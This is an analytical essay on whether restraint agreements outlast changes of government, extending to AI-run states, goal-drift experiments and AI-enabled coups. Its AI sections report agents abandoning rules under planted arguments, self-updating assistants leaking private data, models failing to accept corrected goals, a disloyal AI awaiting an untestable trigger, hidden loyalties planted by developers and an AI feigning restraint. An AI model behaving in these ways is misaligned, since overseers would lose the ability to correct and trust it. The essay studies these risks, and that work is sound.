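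Ayatollah Khomeini's government had little interest in nuclear power at first, so it gave up nothing by staying in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in the mid-1980s Iran began secretly buying enrichment technology. In 2005 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects members' nuclear sites, found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had run a nuclear weapons programme until 2003.

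Iran remained a member but broke some of its promises. Membership gave it a legal claim to civilian technology, while leaving would have signalled that it intended to build a bomb. The revolution may have had less to do with the breaches than Iran's regional situation did. They began years after the revolution, under leaders who had by then fought a long war, and the shah himself had shown some interest in a weapons option.

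### What separates the cases

| Agreement | Change of government | Parties | Legislature approved? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal | Obama to Trump, 2017 | 7 | No | US left in 2018 |
| Agreed Framework | Clinton to Bush, 2001 | 2 | No | Collapsed in 2002 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Clinton to Bush, 2001 | 2 | Yes | US withdrew in 2002 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Coups and transitions in several members | 12, now over 50 | Yes | Kept |
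| START I and Lisbon Protocol | Soviet Union to four nuclear successors | 2, then 5 | Yes | Kept |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Iranian revolution, 1979 | About 190 | Yes | Iran stayed in but broke inspection rules |

Legislative approval seems to help an agreement survive a change of government, but it isn't enough. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on his own authority, although the Senate had approved it almost unanimously. The effect of approval is also hard to separate from the effect of the political support needed to win it. Obama could not get the Iran nuclear deal through the Senate as a treaty because so many senators opposed it, and their opposition would have threatened the deal in any legal form.

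The number of parties to an agreement is a weaker explanation for whether it survives. Seven governments joined the Iran deal, and when the United States withdrew, the other five that had negotiated with Iran wanted to save it. Chinese buyers kept buying Iranian oil, but most large European companies stopped trading with Iran for fear of American penalties. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every country has joined. A large membership probably makes leaving more difficult diplomatically, but it cannot make up for the loss of a member whose cooperation the others need.

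Outside inducements worked with Ukraine and failed with North Korea, possibly because of when they were to be delivered. Ukraine received reactor fuel while it was shipping out the warheads. North Korea was to get oil every year and reactors years later, so its reward depended on several American Congresses and at least two presidents keeping a promise. Iran's sanctions relief also depended on later American governments. When the government providing an inducement may change, the agreement relies on successors to keep two promises, one to provide the inducement and one to show restraint.

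The successor's gain from leaving an agreement fits the cases best, but the argument is circular if the only evidence that Bush gained from leaving the missile treaty is that he left it. What Bush and Trump said before taking office is better evidence. Each had campaigned against the agreement he later left, and Republicans in Congress had attacked the Agreed Framework since 1994. By contrast, escaping a treaty on nuclear weapons or Antarctica was not a motive for overthrowing the shah or Chile's President Allende.

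Leaders who oppose an agreement beforehand do not always withdraw from it. Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 against SALT II, an arms control treaty that the Senate never approved, but largely kept to its limits until 1986. Kuchma also had doubts in 1993. A foreign government can at least look for this warning sign before an election, whereas it cannot observe the true intentions of a party in power.

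All three failures involved the United States at a time when no other country could punish it severely. Most of the governments that kept their promises were weaker than the states that wanted them kept. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether the agreements failed because American presidents can withdraw so easily or because the United States had so little to fear. The alliance research found that democracies were fairly steady when a new coalition took over, but that offers little reassurance if a single official can end the promise.

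Six cases cannot settle much in any event. Suppose that a characteristic with no effect at all is present in three of them. The chance that these will be exactly the three failures is 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three cases out of six. If a researcher examines four unrelated characteristics of this kind, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19$$

or nearly one in five. The real cases are worse than a random sample, since spectacular failures are easier to remember than treaties that nobody thought of leaving. They are also not independent, because Bush ended one agreement and presided over the collapse of another within a year. The histories are more useful for showing how an agreement can fail than for estimating how often it will.

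### The American–Chinese dialogue on AI

A new arrangement between the United States and China will soon provide another case. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the first exchange took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

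At those consultations, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The Americans kept their export controls on advanced chips out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House added that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

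Bessent has since said the talks will cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, before the November round, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

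Neither country has promised not to build anything. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as vital to their rivalry, which makes strong joint action very difficult. Their dialogue could lead to a promise of restraint, but a successor who ended the talks before then would not be breaking one.

R Street's commentary, written shortly before the Beijing summit, recommends talks and crisis channels but no binding limits, because AI development is hard to verify and the side that cheats would gain an advantage. It cites the Soviet germ-weapons programme and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships until Japan pulled out. The Soviet example supports this argument well, but the Japanese one supports a different lesson. Battleships are among the easiest weapons to count, and Japan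 left openly in 1934 by giving the two years' notice that the treaty required. By then, naval officers who hated the limits had pushed aside those who had accepted them, which better inspection would not have prevented.

The previous American–Chinese channel on AI did not outlast the government that created it. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the channel disappeared after the 2024 election mainly because of how it was staffed. The Americans had run it through the White House and a State Department envoy, without an institution that had both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. The paper warns that approval by leaders alone produces "a channel, not a process",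 particularly in a country that replaces much of its senior bureaucracy every four years.

The same weakness remains in 2026. Bessent leads on AI because he leads on trade and has the president's confidence, but his department has little experience with the subject. A later treasury secretary may have neither the interest nor the mandate. The American government's best model testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no power to regulate, and the White House forced out the center's new head in April after four days. Asia Society finds a similar gap in China, which has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. Asia Society argues that without better institutions even willing leaders may achieve little, though it doesn't claim that such institutions would overcome mistrust.

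Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders, ABC News reported. Other analysts, in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), expect trouble sooner, saying that new American chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics of Washington could all test the relationship. The AI talks began inside the trade consultations, so they could also suffer if the trade truce lapses. The truce currently runs only until January 10, 2027.

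In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "As long as you and I are in charge", as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029. His successor will inherit no treaty and could end the dialogue by not appointing anyone to continue it. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons has fared better than the Geneva channel, and Asia Society still counts it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. But the next administration only had to leave an existing practice alone to uphold the statement, whereas an incident channel needs people on both sides who know what to report and will answer when the other side calls.

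## Whether a state run by AI would change its aims less often

Every human government must hand over to a successor before long, but a governing AI might not have to. Its builders could store a copy and run the same system a century later, with the aims it had when the state signed its treaties. If this worked, the risk of a type shift at each change of government, which ruined the imaginary agreement among ten signatories, might fall close to zero.

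Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and they assume it exists. They discuss what is technically feasible and say little about whether anyone would want to build such institutions.

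The argument has four main premises. The first three are that an institution can store its aims without loss, build AI systems that share them, and stop those systems from drifting. The fourth is that several of the usual causes of political change disappear because such systems do not age, die or mutiny.

Finnveden and colleagues call the premise about storage solid, but are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of change. They are especially confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology altogether. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfere.

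### Storing aims without loss

Written rules preserve only part of what their writers wanted. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about dilemmas that new technology creates. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a whole mind instead, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI that has spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders. If a treaty bans "settlement" and somebody later wants to launch a self-repairing telescope, the parties could start up the stored mind and ask whether the founders would have objected.

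Because a computer represents the mind as discrete numbers, the institution can compare copies and repair the damaged ones. Say that each copy of a given bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping between checks. An institution that keeps three copies and goes with the majority gets the bit wrong only if at least two have flipped, which has a probability of

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.0003$$

when $p = 0.01$. Three copies make an error over thirty times less likely than one, and further copies reduce the risk exponentially. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would also keep them far apart, where no single earthquake or fire could reach them all.

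This relies on well-understood engineering, but it protects only a file. A governing AI has to learn about people, events and technologies that did not exist when its builders stored the original, and this learning could change its aims even if the storage is perfect. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and if an AI's values are too, it might change them while learning something else. Even if the wording of an aim stays the same, the meaning of its concepts can shift. For example, an AI that must wait for "humanity" to finish deliberating may one day have to decide whether emulated minds are part of humanity.

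### Building AI that shares the aims

Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably adopt the aims its builders intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution seeking stability would only have to solve an easier version. The AI would need only roughly human ability, and its values would only have to be close to the founders', since one imperfect handover may preserve more than many between human generations. The methods could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban any faster AI it did not trust. They think this version is probably solvable with enough time and investment. But a single signatory of a restraint agreement could not ban its neighbours' AI, so slow and expensive methods might leave it unable to compete.

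Developers now give AI agents many of their goals through written instructions, but an agent can instead act on values that its model picked up in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents a rule and then twelve programming tasks, with ten runs for each condition. In one condition, they told the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it, but planted comments in the code with arguments that repeating it was safer. An agent running on GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule required repeating the check and the comments favored speed, the agent hardly drifted from the rule.

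A governing AI that behaved like this might give up a treaty obligation that its operators had only added to its instructions. If training had taught it to value human life above almost everything, a faction in favour of settlement or a foreign intelligence service could keep sending it reports about threats to Earth until it launched a fleet to save lives. Restraint would probably last longer if training instilled it directly, but even that might not be enough, because one of the three agents, Grok Code Fast 1, gave in to arguments against protecting privacy. The experiment covered only three pairs of values and forced the agents into rather artificial choices.

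### Checking for drift

Finnveden and colleagues do not assume that an AI will never drift. They suggest several ways for an institution to catch or prevent it:

- For an important or unfamiliar decision, it can start up the original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know.
- It can frequently reset the AI systems that do routine work to a well-tested state.
- Where a job requires long experience, copies that have seen less of the same material can check the experienced system's work.
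- Other AI systems can put a copy through simulated crises and examine its internal workings for signs of disloyalty.
- Many copies with slightly different histories can each make a judgement, and the majority decides.

According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution with all these methods could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

Majority votes remove random drift, but they do nothing about a mistake that every copy makes. Let $e$ be the chance that one copy goes wrong independently, and $q$ the chance that something misleads all of them at once. With three copies, the chance of a wrong decision is

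$$q + (1-q)(3e^2 - 2e^3)$$

If $e$ is 1 per cent and $q$ is 0.1 per cent (both invented), this comes to about 0.13 per cent. A thousand copies would lower it to 0.1 per cent, and no number of copies could lower it further.

A persuasive argument could mislead all the copies at once. Finnveden and colleagues would present the evidence to different copies in different orders and treat it as a warning sign if the order changed the verdict. A very cautious institution could keep its AI away from any argument that reliably changed the AI's values, or even stop all philosophy that might lead to drift. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would go that far. If a party to a long reflection did, it would defeat the purpose of the reflection.

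#### What happens to today's agents

The experiments so far have tested much simpler systems, without most of these safeguards. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund for thirty quarters. Each model had one goal, such as maximising profits, while emails and news reports pushed it towards another, such as cutting emissions. On a scale from 0 (no drift from the assigned goal) to 1 (the greatest possible drift), the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when simply told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when simply told to minimise emissions. Telling them to ignore every other goal reduced the drift considerably.

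*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models from several developers and a firmly worded instruction. The newer models showed practically no drift over the thirty quarters. GPT-4o mini, the only model kept from the earlier study, still drifted under the same instruction, so the wording alone does not explain the improvement.

An agent that rewrites its own procedures is a harder test, and probably a better guide to how a governing AI would behave. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants 48 sequences of tasks to do for a fictional user with years of emails, health records and bank details. The assistants could change their operating rules, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback in the early tasks. The researchers then switched off these updates and ran the same safety tests on each assistant and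 on an otherwise identical one that had never updated itself.

The assistants that had updated themselves completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison. They also committed safety failures that the unchanged assistants did not, such as passing on private information that a task did not require. But the researchers had searched for tasks on which the two would behave differently, so the results show that this kind of drift happens, not how common it is. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) also reports that agents can lose their alignment as they learn during use, and that current alignment methods offer limited protection.

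In Das and colleagues' experiment, every change was in files outside the model's weights, and monitoring the assistants' written reasoning caught unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. Resetting the assistants would have removed their bad habits, but also the improvements that made the updates worthwhile. A state that reset its governing AI every week would face the same trade-off on a larger scale.

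#### How much testing can prove

An AI's clearest advantage over a human government is that it is easier to test. A laboratory could put copies of a governing AI through 35,500 simulated crises without waiting for an election. The ten signatories would need 35,500 changes of government to provide as many trials.

Experiments are still far from showing that an AI would keep its aims as reliably as the ten states needed. In the hardest tests that Arike and colleagues ran, a model had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to its original one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell all the shares left over from the temporary goal. By the rule used for governments, 240 runs without such drift imply a risk below about 1.25 per cent per run. That upper limit is over 150 times the 0.008 per cent per change that the ten states needed.

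More runs would lower that figure, but only for situations like the ones in the test, and nobody can accurately simulate thirty years of governing a country. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a disloyal AI might wait for a signal its testers could not produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. They propose supervising the AI whenever such an input appears.

### When a new model takes over

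Past governments changed partly because their leaders aged and died, though it is unclear how much this mattered. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. An AI would not age, and if it had copies in many places, assassins would pose little threat to it.

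At present, though, AI models are replaced much sooner than dictators. Within 16 months, the drift experiments moved from GPT-4o (Arike and colleagues, May 2025) to GPT-5.1 (Menon and colleagues, March 2026) and then to GPT 5.6 Luna (Das and colleagues, September 2026). Developers replace their models because the new ones are more capable, and a state competing with other AI-run states would have the same reason to replace its own.

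A state that replaced its governing AI every six months would go through sixteen handovers in eight years, the time the earlier examples assumed between changes of human government. With a 2 per cent risk at each handover, its promise would have about a 2 per cent chance of lasting a century, compared with 78 per cent for a human-run state. To match that, the AI-run state would have to reduce the risk to about 0.13 per cent per handover.

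Training that has nothing to do with values can still change a model's values. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, gave four small open models further training and tracked their answers to 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training one of them, a small version of Llama 3, on real chatbot conversations made it 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally on immigration, and nearly all of that change came in the first tenth of the training. When they trained the same model on general instructions instead, neutral answers became only 1 point more likely, and answers in favour of immigration became 15 points more likely.

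The researchers suspect that the conversations had this effect because the chatbot was GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A new model can therefore pick up an older model's attitudes without anyone intending it. In a later stage of training, models learn which of two answers people prefer. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this usually changes values very little, though one method made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more likely. These findings come from small models' answers to questions, which may be weak evidence of what a larger system would do in office. Still, a state that retrained its governing AI to run hospitals better would be wise to check afterwards whether its views on unrelated matters, such as settling space, had changed.

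A new model also takes over its predecessor's unfinished work. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the investment fund until it had drifted from its goal, then had newer models continue from its records for another ten quarters. Several models that had kept to the goal when they started fresh now continued the drift. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. The size of the effect also differed greatly between the fund and the other setting tested, a hospital emergency room. Most of these handovers were between different families of models, so they do not measure whether a new version keeps the values of the version before it. But they show that a sound model can go wrong when it treats its predecessor's mistakes as a precedent.

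#### The succession problem

An AI may also help build its own replacement. Patell and Guest use the term "succession" for the difficulty this creates for promises of restraint. A governing AI that would never order a launch might still help engineers build a system that would. To prevent this, it would have to refuse to work on any successor that was not equally restrained, and every later generation would have to do the same. Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely difficult, since developers cannot yet reliably control the behaviour of even one generation.

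Refusing is also useless if the builders do not need the AI's help. They could train an unrestrained system separately or retrain a copy of the restrained one, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A rival might have to track large amounts of computing hardware throughout the country to be sure that no such system existed. The restrained AI could even contribute without meaning to, by inventing engines that another system later used.

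Patell and Guest also worry about what would happen if the method worked. An AI that stopped engineers from changing its successors' aims would also stop them from correcting mistakes, and someone could use the same method to make a bad principle permanent.

### Who can correct the AI

Another experiment by Menon and colleagues shows how persistence can hinder correction. They told models to maximise profits for fifteen quarters, then rewrote the instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

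GPT-5.1 resisted pressure to drift and accepted the new goal, so an AI can be steady and still be easy to correct. But if such an AI governed, its aims would be only as steady as those of the people who write its instructions, so a new cabinet could still break an earlier promise by changing the instructions.

Its builders could remove this risk by making the AI impossible to correct, but then any mistake they had made would be permanent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they gave it the wrong aims, and that otherwise it keeps the promise forever. If human governments have a 2 per cent risk of breaking the promise every eight years, their cumulative risk reaches 10 per cent after about 42 years, so they would be the safer choice for any shorter promise. Over a thousand years, they would have only an 8 per cent chance of keeping it, compared with 90 per cent for the AI. These figures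 are invented, and they favour the AI because they don't allow for any drift in its aims. They also leave out everything else a government does, and an AI with the wrong aims would presumably govern badly in other ways.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could be good for an institution to resist every change except those from sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would protect a promise of restraint from accidental drift but not from an election, and the president who left the Iran deal came to power through an election. Still, many citizens might not accept anything stricter.

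### Mutinies and coups

Rules about who may correct the AI only matter as long as people follow them. Human rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders or join a coup. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime could end this dependence by giving the essential jobs to AI systems that shared its aims. It could also afford to use AI to watch everyone else. In 2022, hardware with about as much computing power as a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour to rent, and they expect the price to fall a lot.

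The same automation could also make it easier to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that coups have always required many people's cooperation, and that AI could replace those people. A head of government might staff the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to one person. A developer could hide a loyalty to itself in models that the army later adopted, and those models might pass it on to the systems they helped to build. A small group might also have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

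Any of these would be an internal regime change. If the AI obeyed whoever held the right credentials, the state's aims could change overnight without any change in the AI itself.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. An army of AI systems that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers used to provide. It would also make mutiny possible again, because the AI would have to judge which orders were unlawful.

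### One signatory among several

The strongest claims in *AGI and Lock-in* concern an institution whose military and economic power nobody can challenge, but a state that signs a restraint agreement has equals. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and the paper predicts that foreign intervention will disappear as a source of instability only if something like a world government forms. Until then, the state's rivals could invade it, sabotage its AI or build better AI. The state also could not safely halt technological progress to keep its aims from drifting, because it would fall behind.

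In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill argues that even a country that does not dominate the world could give an AGI the goal of enforcing its constitution, and build its military and police AI to obey that constitution. It could also restart the original AGI from time to time to check on later versions, as if Americans could still consult Madison and Hamilton. MacAskill thinks this arrangement could last indefinitely if the country later came to dominate the world or kept its share of global power.

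Some of the changes MacAskill discusses would make states' aims more stable even if humans still governed them. Rulers might live indefinitely. Most new beings would probably be AI systems whose designers chose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences. People might even fix their own beliefs so that no evidence could change them. The coalition supporting a government could then stay the same for centuries, but this would reassure a rival only if the coalition already favoured restraint.

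A country could also keep its share of power if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill suggests that this could plausibly happen once different groups occupy different star systems, but the signatories of a long reflection would have agreed to postpone settling them.

Countries that cannot dominate one another might share an enforcer. MacAskill describes a treaty under which two countries align all their military and police AI with the treaty itself. Each would have to verify that the other had no forces outside it, which would take much better methods of interpreting a model's weights than exist today. If every major power joined, they would together have the dominance that each lacked alone. Finnveden and colleagues likewise speculate that AI built to enforce a compromise could solve commitment problems between states. States' promises would then depend much less on their governments,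 but the states would need to trust one another long enough to build the system.

The government of an AI-run state could work towards permanent stability in stages. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. If each stage had a 5 per cent chance of failure, the government would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting through seven stages, which together last 1,270 years. If it instead faced a 5 per cent risk every ten years, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 0.6 per cent.

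The difference comes entirely from the assumption that each success doubles the length of the next stage. MacAskill is not confident that events will go this way, though he thinks it reasonably likely that something in our lifetimes will shape the very long-term future. His example is a world government, which has no foreign rivals. A country that handed power to AI soon would have to get through the first ten years with systems that may not be much steadier than those in the experiments. Competition from other states would also push it to replace those systems every few months.

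## Why fixed values do not guarantee fixed restraint

Even if engineers succeed in making a governing AI keep the same aims for a thousand years, it might still break its promise of restraint. Its values led it to make the promise, but those values guarantee that it will keep the promise only if keeping it serves them in every situation the state meets. A thermostat with a fixed setting turns the heating on in January and off in July, and fixed values can likewise call for different actions as circumstances change.

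The notation used earlier to test why a promise failed makes the gap easy to see. There, $K(d, c)$ was 1 if decision-makers $d$ would keep the promise in circumstances $c$. A perfect value lock holds $d$ constant. The state signed because $K(d, c_0) = 1$, but its partners need

$$K(d, c) = 1 \text{ for every } c \text{ that may arise}$$

and the lock has no control over $c$. Finnveden and colleagues are careful about this in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They claim that an institution could pursue its values until something external stops it, "or until the values in question imply that they should stop".

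A change of regime is only one of the four explanations for a broken promise. A value lock does not remove the other three, which are a power shift, new information and an intention to cheat from the start. Suppose that in every eight years a human-run state has a 2 per cent risk of electing a government that would break the promise, and another 2 per cent risk of meeting circumstances in which even the government that signed it would have broken it. The promise then has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. A perfect lock removes the electoral risk and raises these chances to 78 and 8 per cent, so the promise would still probably fail within a thousand years.

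### What the builders could lock

People who talk about locking a state's values may have any of three things in mind:

- Its final aims, meaning what it wants for its own sake, such as the survival of its people.
- A disposition to keep promises, even when breaking them would serve its final aims better.
- The terms of one agreement, such as a rule against launching ships beyond the solar system, which it follows whatever else it wants.

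Finnveden and colleagues give examples of goals that an institution could preserve. One is always to do what a particular group of people would have wanted, which is a final aim. Another is to enforce a ban on certain weapons, which is closer to locking the terms of an agreement. MacAskill's proposal for military AI that enforces a treaty is also closer to locking terms. Locking a final aim can lead to very different behaviour from locking terms.

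#### A patient expansionist

An AI-run state that wants to control as many star systems as possible might sign a restraint agreement while it is weak. If its builders have locked only its final aims, it will break the promise once it has the engines to reach those systems. The lock makes this more certain, because a human government with the same ambition might lose office first. The AI also has little reason to hurry, since it loses only a small share of the reachable galaxies with each year of waiting, so it could keep the agreement for centuries. Patell and Guest worry about this kind of aggressor, which feigns restraint until it has a decisive advantage.

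The same state would stay at home even when it could win if it were permanently committed to keeping its promises. It would also stay at home if it were permanently committed only to the treaty's terms, but it would then do anything those terms allowed. For example, if the treaty defined settlement as sending people, the state might send robots that could build cities later.

#### A benevolent state that changes its estimate

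Suppose a state cares only about human lives and signed because it feared that haste would lead to a permanent mistake. It then put the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill everyone on Earth at one in a million. With ten billion people, that is 10,000 expected deaths a year, which it accepted in order to wait. New evidence later persuades it that the true chance is one in a thousand, or ten million expected deaths a year, and that colonies would prevent most of the loss. With the same aims as before, it now concludes that it should launch.

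A disposition to keep promises would stop the AI from breaking them only if it made no exception for emergencies. Most people would want an exception, so that someone could miss a lunch appointment to save a drowning child. But the partners would then depend on the AI's judgement of what counts as an emergency, and the experiments with coding agents suggest that outsiders could manipulate that judgement. A lock on the terms would hold in real emergencies as well as false ones.

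#### A signatory with a fast-growing neighbour

The last state has no interest in the stars and wants only to preserve its way of life, but a power that never signed the agreement is growing quickly. Finnveden and colleagues mention a historical parallel in Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

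With the payoffs from the example of states A and B, the signatory will abandon restraint once it thinks the outsider is more likely than not to launch. If it is disposed to keep promises, it might at least warn its partners and ask them to release it. A lock on the terms would prevent it from launching while the outsider took everything, which would help neither it nor its partners.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

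Of the three, a lock on promise-keeping looks the most useful to partners. They could trust it more easily if a state had good reason to adopt a disposition to keep its promises and to act on it. The philosopher David Gauthier argued from the 1970s onwards that rational agents have such a reason. His "constrained maximiser" pursues its own aims but keeps mutually beneficial agreements even when breaking them would serve those aims better. In Mintoff's summary, the argument requires that the other agents be cooperative enough themselves and that everyone know enough about everyone else's dispositions.

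In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they helped each other harvest. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. Once the neighbour has helped him, returning the help would take work and gain him nothing. The neighbour foresees this and stays away, so each harvests alone.

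The farmer cannot solve this problem by lying, because the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. The farmer also cannot sincerely promise to help if he believes he will have sufficient reason not to. Gauthier concludes that always choosing the best act at the moment of acting is a flawed way to deliberate, since people who do so can expect to do worse by their own standards. He proposes that a rational agent should keep an assurance if doing so leaves the agent better off than giving no assurance would have.

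This would solve the original problem between A and B. Once A has its engines, it would break its promise to get 90 if it were an ordinary maximiser. If A reasoned like Gauthier's agent, it would compare the 50 it gets by keeping its word with the 30 it would have got from a race if it had never promised. It would then keep its word, so B could safely wait. Gauthier also sets aside changes of mind that come from changed values, so his argument fits a state with locked values better than a democracy.

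But Gauthier's rational agent does not keep every promise. If the outsider is about to launch, A gets 10 by keeping its word, less than the 30 it would have had without the agreement. Gauthier calls such an assurance foolish, and his agent need not honour it. The benevolent state may also break its promise if it believes that more people have died under the agreement than would have died without it. Oddly, the patient expansionist is the one his rule restrains. The rule also leaves each state to estimate what would have happened without the agreement, which after two centuries would be mostly guesswork.

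#### Promises that carry a risk

Gauthier uses another version of the harvest to test whether A could promise unconditionally and accept the risk that things turn out badly. Exchanging help is worth 8 to the farmer if he is lucky (a probability of 0.8) and nothing if he is unlucky. Harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange has an expected value of 6.4, so he would like to promise. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 when he could have had 5, so he can sincerely promise only to help if he is lucky. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns the help, 0 if he does not and 9 without a deal. The conditional promise has an expected value of only 8 for the neighbour, so he refuses it.

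Gauthier's remedy is a general policy of keeping risky promises. An agent with this policy can accept a loss on one promise if the policy as a whole still leaves it better off. However, no policy can justify a loss that outweighs everything the policy could ever bring. Gauthier makes this point about "apocalyptic" threats, and it seems to apply to promises too. Losing the stars forever might well be a loss on that scale. If so, Gauthier's agent would be a dependable partner in ordinary treaties but a less dependable one in a long reflection.

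Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's case works only for a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers who are not rational actors. But the signatories of a restraint agreement would all be choosing their dispositions while taking one another into account.

### Kavka's toxin

A rational agent may also be unable to sincerely intend to keep such a promise. In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you had the intention at midnight, you receive the money in the morning and keep it whether or not you drink.

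Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out why Kavka thinks you cannot win. By the afternoon you will already have the money or have missed it, so you will have no good reason to drink and a strong reason not to. You know this tonight. Nobody can intend to do something while believing that there will be no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to, so you cannot form the intention. Philosophers still disagree about what exactly stops you, as Rudy-Hiller (2019) notes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*

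State A is in a similar position, with B's patience in place of the million dollars and A's later restraint in place of drinking the toxin. By the time A has its engines, B has already waited, so A's restraint can no longer affect whether B waits.

Kavka also described a version for states in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). A nation can deter a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because spies might discover a bluff. Yet if deterrence failed, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Promises of restraint are more demanding in one respect, because a nation has to keep a successful promise year after year but never has to carry out a successful threat.

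Gauthier says you should drink the toxin. He expects even his critics to agree that, if it were the only way to win the money, it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning. Deciding to drink and then drinking wins the same money and lets you sleep better. Levy replies that the money gives you a reason to form the intention but no reason to drink, so it doesn't make drinking rational.

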